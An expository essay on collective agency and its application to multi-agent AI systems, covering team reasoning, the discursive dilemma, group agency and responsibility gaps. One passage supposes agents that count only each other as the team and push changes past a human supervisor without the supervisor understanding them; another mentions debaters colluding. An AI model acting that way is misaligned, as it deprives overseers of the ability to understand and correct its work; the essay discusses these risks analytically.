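It seems obvious that both should choose high. Yet a player who asks "what should I do?" cannot get there by the usual reasoning. Let p be the probability that the other player chooses high. Choosing high then has an expected payoff of 10p, and choosing low has an expected payoff of 1 − p, so high is better if

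10p > 1 − p, that is, if p > 1/11.

The player now needs a value for p. But the other player is in the same position, and will choose high only if it thinks the first player is sufficiently likely to do so. Both choosing low is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who is sure the other will choose low does best by choosing low. Gold and Sugden point out that even common knowledge that both players are perfectly rational does not remove this circularity.

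People have no such difficulty. Gold and Sugden cite an experiment in which 56 students played two Hi-Lo games for money. The ratio of the high payoff to the low one was 10 to 1 in one game, as in the table, and 10 to 9 in the other. In each game, 54 of the 56 students chose high.

A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" It compares the four possible pairs of choices, finds that (high, high) is the best for the two of them, and does its part. Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning as an argument. S is the group, U measures how good an outcome is for the group, and A is a combination of actions, one for each member:

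1. I belong to S.
2. Everyone in S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge among them.
3. Everyone in S wants U to be as large as possible, and this too is common knowledge.
4. A makes U as large as possible, no other combination does, and all the members have common knowledge of this.

Therefore, I should do my part of A.

To *identify* with a group here means to think of it as a single unit acting toward a single objective. This need not involve warmth or loyalty. The argument therefore requires the reasoner to believe that it belongs to S and to know that the other members think of S as the unit that is acting. If S has only one member, the argument reduces to ordinary individual reasoning.

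The fourth premise limits what team reasoning can do. Liz and Robert, for example, have four equally good combinations, one for each floor of the department store. Each can conclude that they should go to the same floor, but neither can work out which one.

Individual reasoners can also end up at (high, high). If each thinks the other equally likely to choose either option, p is 1/2, well above 1/11, and both choose high. Gold and Sugden say the players' intentions are collective only if team reasoning produced them. An investigator who knows only the choices and payoffs cannot tell which kind of reasoning the players used.

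Gold and Sugden think this account and Bratman's can complement each other. Bratman describes people who are committed to making their plans fit together, but leaves open how they work out which actions will achieve their goal. Team reasoning explains how they can do this. Gold and Sugden also think their argument is compatible with Gilbert's general approach, provided identifying with a group is a conscious act of commitment.

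### When the other player may not be a team reasoner

In Hi-Lo the players' interests coincide. In a *prisoner's dilemma* they partly conflict:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | −3, 4 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

An individual reasoner does better by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of −3 if the other defects. Two such players get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Team reasoners choose the combination of actions with the highest average payoff for the two players. That average is 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and ½ if only one cooperates, so team reasoners who know each other to be team reasoners will both cooperate.

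Unselfish players can still fail to cooperate. Suppose each player wants the average payoff to be as high as possible but still reasons alone. If such a player expects the other to defect, it defects too, because cooperating would produce an average of ½ and defecting an average of 1. Two unselfish players who expect each other to defect can therefore end up with the bad outcome, and neither can improve it alone. Gold and Sugden (2007) make this point with different payoffs in *Theories of Team Agency*. They conclude that changing what the players want is not enough, and that the players must also stop treating the decision as one that each of them faces separately.

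*Beyond team-directed reasoning* disputes that this separates the we-mode from the I-mode so cleanly. It argues that team reasoning recommends the same actions as one type of I-mode intention, so individual reasoning with suitable preferences can replace an important part of team reasoning. It also identifies scenarios in which team reasoning does not guarantee cooperation but intentions to promote the group's goal do. If this is right, the fact that agents cooperate well is not good evidence that they are reasoning as a team.

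So far each player has been certain that the other identifies with the pair. Bacharach thought this certainty unrealistic in a prisoner's dilemma. A player may see the game as a problem "for us" or "for me", which he compared to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Suppose that each player independently reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise defects. Should team reasoners follow the rule "cooperate"?

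Both players are team reasoners with probability w², exactly one is with probability 2w(1 − w), and neither is with probability (1 − w)². The average value of the rule is therefore

3w² + ½ · 2w(1 − w) + 1 · (1 − w)² = 3w² − w + 1.

If the rule is "defect", everyone defects and the value is 1. Cooperation does better when 3w² − w > 0, that is, when w > 1/3. A rule under which only player 1 cooperates, if it is a team reasoner, has the value 1 − w/2, which is always worse than both defecting.

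| Chance that each player team-reasons (w) | Value of "cooperate" | Value of "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.12 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

At w = 0.2, then, a team reasoner should defect for the good of the pair. It has the same goal and reasons in the same way as at w = 0.8, and it acts differently only because its belief about the other player's membership has changed.

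The calculation takes the group's standpoint because it evaluates the rule before either player knows how it will reason. An agent that is already reasoning as a team member might ignore the chance that it would have failed to do so and let down a partner that cooperates. It would then value the rule at 3w + ½(1 − w), which is above 1 when w exceeds 1/5. If w is 1/4, this agent would favour cooperating, although the pair would do better on average under "defect".

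The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a player who cooperated alone got −2 instead of −3, the average would be 1 whether one player defected or both did. "Cooperate" would then be the better rule for any w above zero, and a team reasoner would cooperate even when almost sure the other player would exploit it. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that Bacharach accepted this kind of result and even thought group identification might explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause.

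Sugden does not accept it. For him, team reasoning explains how people cooperate to their mutual advantage, so the group's objective must be good for every member. His team reasoners also do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will do theirs, so they would not cooperate merely because w had reached 0.4. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. A government that ratifies early has made a commitment but need not act on it until enough others have joined. Reason to believe that others will take part can come from public declarations or long experience, as when people in a town regularly give strangers directions.

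Neither version requires a member to know who the other members are. Gold and Sugden illustrate Bacharach's version with an underground organisation in which each member knows only a few others, but has taken an oath and heard that every member takes the same one. Each can then work out what any other member would accept. But the members do need to agree about w. If one player believes w is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.2, the first will cooperate and get −3 because the second will defect, even though both are team reasoners trying to do what is best for the pair.

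### Commitment and group identification in an AI agent

The joint persistent goal, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) defined in *On Acting Together*, captures part of Gilbert's idea because it requires members to tell the others when the job is over. But this is a requirement on each member's own goals and beliefs, and it gives nobody the standing to demand anything. In Gilbert's account, if B fails to tell A, A has a complaint that an uninvolved third agent would not have.

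*Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a reply to Bratman, considers a designer called Dee who can build either Gilbert-style or Bratman-style creatures. The Gilbert-style creatures understand that they cannot remove a commitment unilaterally, and that they risk demands and rebukes if they default. Dee expects them to be more reliable than the Bratman-style ones, but worries that they will be unhappy. Someone who runs software agents has a more practical worry if the agents will not drop a task until their partners release them. Stopping one agent may then require a way to release the whole group, and the owner would need the authority to end a commitment that no member can end alone.

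Besides a message in which B claims chapters 7 to 12, two tests could help show whether B is committed to A. The first is to privately offer B a better job. If B turns the job down, it may simply have a stable intention, but if it asks A to release it before accepting, it is treating the arrangement as one it cannot cancel alone. The second is to make B silently skip a chapter, then see whether A demands the chapter from B before translating it itself, and whether B treats the demand as a reason to put things right. A polite apology would not be enough, since language models learn from text in which people often apologise. Whether B has moral concepts matters less if Gilbert is right that the obligations are not moral ones.

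Testing for group identification is harder. Hi-Lo is a poor test because individual reasoners can easily choose high. The prisoner's dilemma is better if the experimenter varies what the agent believes about its partner. An agent that reasons as Bacharach describes, with U as the average, should switch from defecting to cooperating as w passes 1/3. An agent following Sugden's version would need to be closer to certain before cooperating, and an individual reasoner would defect throughout. The experimenter could also replace the payoffs of 4 and −3 with 6 and −5. The average is still ½, so the Bacharach-style threshold stays at 1/3, but an agent worried about its own losses should become more cautious. Because a model may have seen the textbook game and its standard answers, the experimenter should disguise it as a work task, perhaps choosing how much of a shared computing budget to use.

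A system prompt that reads "you are part of a team" does not ensure that an agent takes the group's standpoint. Gold separates three steps that such a prompt could easily fail to distinguish: noticing that one could reason as a member of a group, treating the group's goal as relevant to one's choice, and acting on it. An agent that repeats "we" in its messages may have taken only the first step.

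An agent may also identify with a different group from the one its developer had in mind. Suppose four agents work under a human supervisor who has to approve each change. If they think the team includes the supervisor, they will count the supervisor's need to understand a change as part of what is good for the group. If they think the team is only the four agents, the best combination of actions may be one that gets changes approved quickly, whether or not the supervisor understands them. The agents are team reasoners in both cases, so the developer has to find out which group they identify with.

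## Third view: an organised group can be an agent in its own right

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that a suitably organised group can be an agent, whether or not its members think of themselves as "we". An insurer could run a claims office with software agents that do not identify with any group. One agent reads the forms, another estimates repair costs, a third looks for fraud, and none has instructions that mention the others. The office still pays the claims that meet its rules, refuses the rest, and adapts if customers start sending photographs instead of forms.

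### What makes a group an agent

List restates the conditions in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about swarms of AI agents. An agent represents its environment, has goals, and can interact with its environment to pursue them. Again, a state counts as a representation or a goal because of the job it does, whatever the agent is made of. In the claims office, an entry stating that a storm damaged a roof on 3 March is a representation if later steps rely on it and the office corrects it in light of new evidence. The rule about which claims to pay is a goal if the office works around obstacles to apply it. The office acts on its environment by sending money.

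No single member needs to have all of this. The fraud agent may aim only to flag suspicious documents, and the agent that estimates repairs may have no information about whether the policy was valid. Jørgensen and colleagues call List and Pettit's account more functionalist than those of Searle, Tuomela and Bratman because it allows a group to be an agent even when its members lack shared beliefs or desires.

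According to List, a crowd moving through a public space fails the conditions, even though it may have emergent properties. Each pedestrian has an opinion about the quickest way to the station, but the crowd has no way of turning these opinions into one of its own. *Collective Wisdom*, which applies List and Pettit's account to expert panels and courts, explains that a group needs an organisational structure for forming joint judgments. This could be a voting procedure, a protocol for deliberation, or anything else that lets the group deliver a joint report.

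### How consistent agents produce an inconsistent group

The obvious procedure is majority voting, which is hard to fault for a single yes-or-no question. List and Pettit's companion paper *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared* cites Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets a short list of attractive conditions, including giving every vote equal weight.

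The problem arises when a group votes on several logically connected questions. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) begins with an example from legal scholarship, a court of three judges. The same problem can arise for three agents, A, B and C, who decide claims in the insurance office. Let p be "the policy was in force on the day of the damage" and q be "the policy covers this kind of damage". The office should pay if and only if both are true.

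| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | yes | yes | yes |
| **B** | yes | no | no |
| **C** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q". This happens because A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and only A accepts both. The office refuses the claim if the agents vote directly on the conclusion, but pays it if they vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results.

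List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. A group can let the majority decide every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

A group may even have to overrule all of its members. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three vote against buying the device. But two of the three accept each premise, so if the group decides by majority vote on each premise, it gives up a pay rise that every member voted to keep.

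### The impossibility result

A cleverer way of counting votes would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet all of the following conditions when a group of two or more judges p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q":

- *Universal domain:* the procedure works for every combination of views that the members could rationally hold.
- *Anonymity:* all members count equally, so exchanging two members' votes never changes the result.
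- *Systematicity:* the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- *Collective rationality:* the group takes a position on every proposition, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The proof is short for three agents. Suppose A, B and C vote as in the table. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Anonymity means that only these numbers matter, and systematicity means that equal numbers must lead to equal results, so the group has to accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it has rejected "not both" and must therefore accept "p and q". That commits it to p, which it has not accepted.

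Every solution violates one of the conditions. Voting on the premises violates systematicity, because the group votes on p and on q but not on "p and q". Somebody then has to decide which propositions are the premises, and the members may have a reason to misreport their views. For example, B thinks the policy was in force, but could block the payment by voting against p.

The agents could instead vote only on whether to pay. The office would then have no position on p or q and could not tell the customer why it had refused. Requiring unanimity also leaves gaps, and in the table's example the office would have no position on anything. Adopting all of A's judgments would give up anonymity.

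List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, considers limiting how freely the members' views can vary. Suppose one can line the members up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it stand to one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, so majority voting is consistent. A, B and C cannot line up in this way. C alone rejects p, B alone rejects q and A alone accepts "p and q", so each of the three would have to stand at one of the two ends.

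### Why a group's judgments can be its own

A committee that meets once could ignore the problem and vote on the conclusion. Ignoring it is harder for a group that has to act over months or years, because its past decisions restrict what it can consistently say later. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September must decide whether to cut other spending.

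Suppose the party will not borrow, and has enough spare money for either promise but not both. A third of its members support both promises, a third support only the tax cut, and a third support only the defence spending. Each promise passes with two-thirds of the vote, but only the members who support both think that other spending has to fall. If the party keeps both promises, it must cut other spending, which two-thirds of its members oppose. Withdrawing either promise would overrule the two-thirds who voted for it.

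Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of their Own*, concludes that some collectivities are organised in a way that gives them a kind of mind "starkly discontinuous" with the minds of their members. The party's position on spending depends on what the party has already committed itself to, rather than being an average of its members' views, and it determines what the party will do next. Pettit does not think that this requires a spirit that exists apart from the members.

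This argument shows that a group's judgment can differ from that of most or all of its members, but it does not show that the group is an agent. Keeping judgments consistent is not enough, since a spreadsheet keeps its totals consistent and no one would call it an agent. The group also needs goals and the ability to act on them.

The office's view also depends on the order of decisions. If the claims agents settle p, then q, and accept whatever follows, the office holds that the policy covers the damage. If they settle p and then vote on whether to pay, they accept p and refuse payment, which commits the office to denying q. The same three agents, with the same opinions, can therefore form an office that holds either view, and questioning each agent separately would not reveal which one it holds.

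### Which sets of AI agents qualify

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that advanced AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, either by design or by emerging from the market for AI services. Four common arrangements of today's AI agents meet List and Pettit's conditions to very different degrees.

The simplest arrangement has an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides up a job and delegates the parts to subagents. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) calls such a system centralised, with a core agent as "central planner". If the orchestrator makes every decision and the subagents only return results, then the system's judgments are just the orchestrator's. The system is certainly an agent, but it is easier to describe as one agent with tools than as a group.

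The group has a stronger claim to be the agent if a subagent that tests software can block a release the orchestrator wants, or if the project would continue towards the same goal under a new orchestrator. To judge this, one has to know who can overrule whom and where the system stores its goals. A list of members may be hard to obtain. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes coordinators that choose specialist agents from other companies during a task, so no human chooses the combination.

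In a *voting ensemble*, several models answer the same question and a program returns the most common answer. When Franklin asked whether this year's incidents were early signs of group agency, List first discussed this kind of pooling. He described a study in which Nicholas Miller used a class's multiple-choice exams to construct a hypothetical student who gave the class's most popular answer to each question. This student did much better on average than the real students.

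Condorcet's jury theorem explains why a group can be right more often than its members. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more such voters join. Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, so they gain less from voting together. List and the economist Franz Dietrich have since studied when collective judgments beat individual ones, and LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026) mentions AI agents as one application.

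But the hypothetical student had no desire to pass the exam. An ensemble that answers isolated questions has something like a representation of the world but no goal or way to act. It comes closer to being an agent if it votes on connected questions, keeps its answers consistent, and other software acts on them.

A *shared memory* can supply this consistency if the members have to treat earlier rulings as settled. Suppose A, B and C decide on Monday that water rising through a drain counts as a flood, and on Tuesday that the standard policy covers floods. On Wednesday a customer with that policy claims for water that rose through a drain, and two of the three would refuse. If the memory is only a record, they can refuse and leave the contradiction in place. If the earlier rulings bind them, they must either pay or openly revise a ruling, and the group then has a view of its own about drains.

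An investigator should therefore check whether the agents consult the record before acting and whether anything makes them resolve contradictions in it. The investigator could also replace all three agents with models that would refuse claims about drains on their own judgement. If the office kept paying these claims, the view would be hard to attribute to its present members.

A *loose pool* of agents that exchange messages, with no common procedure, looks more like the crowd, though it can still affect what its members think. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three language-model agents discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflected privately. Discussion made the agents more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm to some people for a greater benefit to others. This is a good reason to test agents in groups, but it is not evidence of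 a group agent, because the members' own judgments changed, and Pettit's argument depends on a difference between the group's judgment and theirs.

A pool of agents could become an organised group without a leader if its members began voting on what to do next and stuck to the results.

### Responsibility gaps

List had compared groups with AI systems in a 2021 paper. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports List's view in that paper that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". In the interview, List says that group agents were arguably the first artificial agents, and mentions the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest that still exist. Societies have had centuries to work out how to treat group agents, and he thinks this experience provides a template for AI, though not one that carries over directly.

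List considers the *responsibility gap* the most obvious parallel between corporations and AI systems. The gap arises when one of them causes harm and it is not easy to identify any human, or set of humans, who can be held responsible. For corporations, the law can fill the gap by holding the company itself liable even when no employee, manager or board member is. List asks whether harm from AI should instead be treated like harm from an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame. He also points out that the corporate solution is difficult to copy, because a court can strip a company of its assets but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

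Some apparent gaps are failures of record-keeping. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person who gives a task to an agent, which spreads the work over thousands of subagents until no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. Srinivasan proposes requiring systems that record these interactions. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the person or company behind an agent is obscured and cases where there is none. Better records would help only in the first kind of case.

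The legal scholar Daniel Gervais and his co-author John Nay think that autonomy need not create a gap. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they note that courts already infer intent from conduct and impute it to corporations. A court could likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to its developer, deployer or user without granting the system any legal status. If they are right, courts can assign liability for a swarm without first deciding whether it is an agent.

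Moral blame is more demanding. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that a group is culpable for an action only if it could apply an understanding of moral matters to that action. A company of humans gets this understanding from its members. If AI agents take over most of the posts, the company may lose it, at least for some actions, unless humans remain in the right positions. Storrs-Fox believes that a mixed group with the right structure can be held responsible for what its AI members do, and would therefore often require AI agents to act only as members of such groups. On this view, even a well-organised swarm with no human members would not be culpable unless AI agents can understand moral matters themselves. Fourie cites List for the opposing view that suitably organised collectives can be moral agents without collective consciousness.

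### Is the group agent a useful fiction?

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez denies that corporations are agents in any literal sense. As Fourie summarises his argument, a corporation's actions always originate in its members. Individual people have *intrinsic* intentionality because each has a conscious mind with beliefs and purposes. Groups have only *as-if* intentionality, meaning that we treat them as though they had purposes, either by analogy or because it is legally convenient.

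List replies that our best social science represents firms, courts and states as goal-directed agents and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. He takes this as a reason to be a realist about their agency. A fictionalist can answer that we may need such explanations only because we cannot keep track of thousands of employees. This dispute seems hard to settle for human organisations, because both sides can accept the same predictions.

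Velasquez's distinction is a weaker objection when the group's members are software agents. If only conscious minds have intrinsic intentionality, and language models are not conscious, then the members of a swarm lack it just as the swarm does. The distinction would then give an overseer no reason to regard the individual agent as real and the group as a fiction.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes using the United States Supreme Court to test whether a group has a mind of its own. When the court faces a discursive dilemma, its officially stated premises may differ from the reasons most of its judges support. If later cases give both equal weight, this suggests that the court has a mind of its own. If they give more weight to the reasons most judges supported, the court's view reduces to theirs. One could run a similar test on the claims office by checking whether later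 decisions follow the recorded rulings or the agents' own opinions.

### Do the members' intentions explain everything?

Ludwig's objection rests on his analysis of group sentences as well as on consciousness. On that analysis, "the office paid the claim" is only about what its members did. The discursive dilemma need not count against this view. Once we know how A, B and C voted and which rule they followed, we can explain why the office paid, and positing a further agent seems to add nothing to the explanation.

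A defender of group agents can accept that the votes, the rule and the earlier rulings together fix what the office thinks. But the members' views on a question do not by themselves fix the group's view on that question. Suppose that in a second office, one agent accepts both p and q, and the other two reject p but accept q. One agent in three supports payment there, as in the office of A, B and C. If both offices vote on the premises, the office of A, B and C pays and the second office refuses.

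Ludwig could reply that the rule works only because the members intend to follow it. This is a strong reply for a committee of people, since usually a member notices a contradiction and insists on removing it. In a software system, though, the check for contradictions may be code outside every agent. The designer of that code intended the office to treat earlier rulings as settled, but had no intention about drains.

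An explanation that mentions only individuals is still possible, but it has to include the designer and the whole history of votes. The explanation that the office counts drain water as a flood is much shorter, and it is enough to predict what will happen to next week's claim.

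## Fourth view: a collective agent is whatever is best predicted as one

On the fourth view, a set of agents is a collective agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal. If treating the claims office as one agent is enough to predict next week's claim, perhaps nothing more is needed for the office to be an agent. The members' intentions and their beliefs about one another matter only so far as they affect the joint behaviour.

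The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the example of a chess computer. Moen (2019) explains in *Redundant Group Agency* that one could try to predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, but this would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that the computer knows the rules, wants to win and will pick a good move. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, and on his account anything we can reliably predict in this way is an agent. According to Moen, List and Pettit rely on the same principle when they count groups as agents, but they also ask what kind of organisation makes the predictions succeed. Jørgensen and colleagues define what counts as a successful prediction without specifying how the group must be organised.

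### Agents as mechanisms that respond

This approach starts with a *causal game*, a diagram of the decisions made by one or more agents, the chance events and the payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. Each decision, chance event and payoff has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines how it turns out. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's policy. A delivery agent might have the policy "take the motorway unless the traffic report is bad", and it might adopt a different policy if the toll went up or other drivers changed their policies.

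A mechanism counts as an agent only relative to a utility function U and a standard of rationality. If the standard is best response, the mechanism must choose a best response, with U as the payoff, in every *context*, meaning every possible setting of the other mechanisms. This includes contexts that have never arisen, so a record of past behaviour can't establish that something is an agent in this sense. An investigator has to change the context or use a model to predict what would happen if it changed.

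In another way, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because any system maximises a constant utility. For example, a stone whose utility is 7 whatever happens maximises it by lying still. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two contexts, which excludes the stone.

The definition still includes some odd cases. Suppose a delivery program switches to a new policy whenever the toll changes, regardless of cost or time. It meets the definition because its policy varies and it too maximises a constant utility. The condition is only useful together with a utility that ranks some outcomes above others and so yields predictions that could be wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency.

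### From the members to the group

To find out whether several agents form one, they compare two models. The low-level model has a mechanism for each member, while the high-level model treats the members as a single agent. Two translations connect the models. One summarises the members' behaviour as behaviour of the group (τ), and the other converts a change made to the members into a change made to the group (ω). The high-level model is an *abstraction* of the low-level one if, for every permitted change y,

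P(τ(members' behaviour) after y) = P(group's behaviour after ω(y)).

So if we change the members, let them settle and then summarise the result, we must get the same answer as if we had translated the change to the group level and applied it there. The two models must also agree when nobody changes anything.

Suppose eight software agents trade server hours on a cloud platform. Four of them want one hour each, valued at 10, 8, 6 and 4 credits. The other four each have one hour to sell, for at least 3, 5, 7 and 9 credits. At a price between 6 and 7, two hours change hands. A single agent maximizing the traders' combined gains would also arrange two trades, gaining 7 and 3 credits, and would leave out a third because it would lose 1.

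Now the platform charges buyers a fee of 4 credits an hour. In the low-level model, the two buyers willing to pay the most will now offer sellers at most 6 and 4, so at a price between 4 and 5 only one trade goes through. In the high-level model, the fee makes each trade cost 4 more, so the first trade still gains 3 but the second would lose 1. The single agent therefore also makes one trade. If we look only at the number of trades and consider only fees of this kind, the eight traders behave as one agent.

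Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, a candidate is not a non-trivial agent if every mechanism that makes it up is fixed. For example, the lamps on a street may each switch on when a sensor registers darkness. They respond to nightfall, but the rule inside each lamp is fixed because it would stay the same if electricity became more expensive or the street closed to traffic. The first condition is that the high-level model must be an abstraction in which every possible change to the group corresponds to some change to the members. The second is that the summary must preserve every difference in the inputs that the candidate reacts to. Under these conditions, the group's policy can't depend on the circumstances if no member's policy does.

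The requirement about inputs is needed because a careless summary of them can make a fixed rule look flexible. If the lamps switched on at nightfall but not in fog, and the summary recorded both conditions as "dark", the street would seem to change its policy when the weather changed.

One proposed use of such results is in *debate*, a safety technique in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded. The proposition would give some assurance about debaters with fixed strategies, but none about debaters that revise their strategies in response to each other. If the proposition's conditions fail, that also does not show that a collective agent exists. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the proposition as a first example and want a more complete theory.

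### Different goals can make one agent, and a shared goal may not

The main worked example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is accuracy, whether rewards are high or low, while the actor's objective is a high prediction, whether or not the reward follows.

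Suppose action 1 leads to a green state with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a red one, while action 0 leads to green with probability 0.3. The reward arrives with probability 0.9 in the green state and 0.2 in the red. The most accurate predictions are then

action 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

action 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

and the actor takes action 1. If the designer swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's predictions become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. An agent that cared only about the reward would compare the same numbers and make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for any such probabilities, so the one-agent model is an abstraction of the pair.

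This solves a puzzle about the design. A standard method for reading incentives off a diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state, yet the system as a whole plainly steers towards rewarding states. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one could redraw the pair as a single agent, but they gave no argument for doing so, and the abstraction supplies one.

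The result depends on the critic continuing to learn. If someone froze its predictions before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1 and the pair would no longer seek the reward. The example is also a modest case of collective agency, because the high-level model leaves out the critic and gives the actor a new goal. Still, neither component needs a belief about a group, and neither has the goal that best predicts what they do together.

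Conversely, and more surprisingly, the one-agent model can fail even when two agents have exactly the same goal. One version of Hi-Lo pays each agent 2 if both choose high and 1 if both choose low. As before, agents that play best responses to each other can settle on either option, but a single agent choosing for both would always choose high.

It succeeds if each agent instead chooses as though the other will respond to its choice. Each then picks high, expecting the other to follow, and the pair behaves like one agent. Unlike Bacharach's team reasoners, these agents need not think of themselves as a group, but an observer could not tell the difference from their choices.

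### Five countries that vote on pollution

Most real groups will fit a one-agent model only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which the size of the prediction error indicates how far a group behaves as an agent. It contains five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five, each of its citizens has the utility

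U = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers then lower the citizens' values of a by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

The high-level model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, using A, B and D for its parameters. When no country can do better by changing its own pollution alone, each country's level is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

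A neural network learned from 1,000 sample interventions how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences. The researchers tested it on 500 new interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention. These are the average errors, added up over the five countries:

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error with each country as an agent | Effect of the one-agent model |
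|---|---|---|---|
| **VCG** | 1.254 | 0.062 | error falls by 95.0% |
| **Median** | 1.248 | 0.142 | error falls by 88.6% |
| **Random dictator** | 4.645 | 5.077 | error rises by 9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments between them make honest reporting worthwhile, and the country adopts the level that maximises the sum of their utilities. This sum has the same form as the individual utilities, so the country is an agent by construction. The small remaining error reflects what the network failed to learn.

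The result for median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. It may partly depend on the question the citizens vote on. Pollution is a single quantity, so the citizens' preferred levels can be ordered from low to high, and the majority cannot contradict itself as it did in the claims office. A vote on several connected questions would be a harder test.

Under the third rule, each country picks a citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues say only that the translation is difficult to learn in this case, but the reason is fairly clear. The same intervention can lead to very different pollution levels depending on which citizens are picked, and the network receives no information about who they are. Each country pursues its chosen citizen's goals quite consistently on any one occasion, but the choice varies across occasions, so there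 is no single goal for the network to find.

The citizens and their preferences are the same in all three simulations, so knowing what each citizen wants would not be enough to tell which countries behave as agents. An investigator would need to know the voting rule or see how the countries react to change.

The simulation assumes that the citizens reach an equilibrium, and the framework describes behaviour only once it has settled, so it doesn't easily cover agents that are still learning or whose strategies keep cycling in response to one another. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents as a possible application but report no experiments with them.

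### Ten language models and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, experimented with language models to test whether a group's present state predicts its future better than its members' states do. In each round of the game he used, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the proposals add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not see one another's guesses and do not know how many agents are in the group. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

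The obvious strategy, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, fails if every agent uses it. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 73. They all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8. The last two guesses give sums of 70 and 80, and the group is stuck, because identical guesses can produce only multiples of ten. To reach 73, the agents must make different guesses. For example, seven could guess 7 while the other three guess 8.

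Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third of the groups received only the rules and the advice to guess midpoints. In another third, each agent also received a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The remaining groups had personas and were also told to consider what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

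One of his measures, which we can call macro-synergy, is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Vₜ is the group's error in round t (the sum of the guesses minus the target), and Xₖ,ₜ is the amount by which agent k's guess differs from an equal share of the target. I(X; Y) is *mutual information*, or how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. S is positive if the group's present error provides more information about its next error than the total obtained by taking each member's guess separately and adding up the results.

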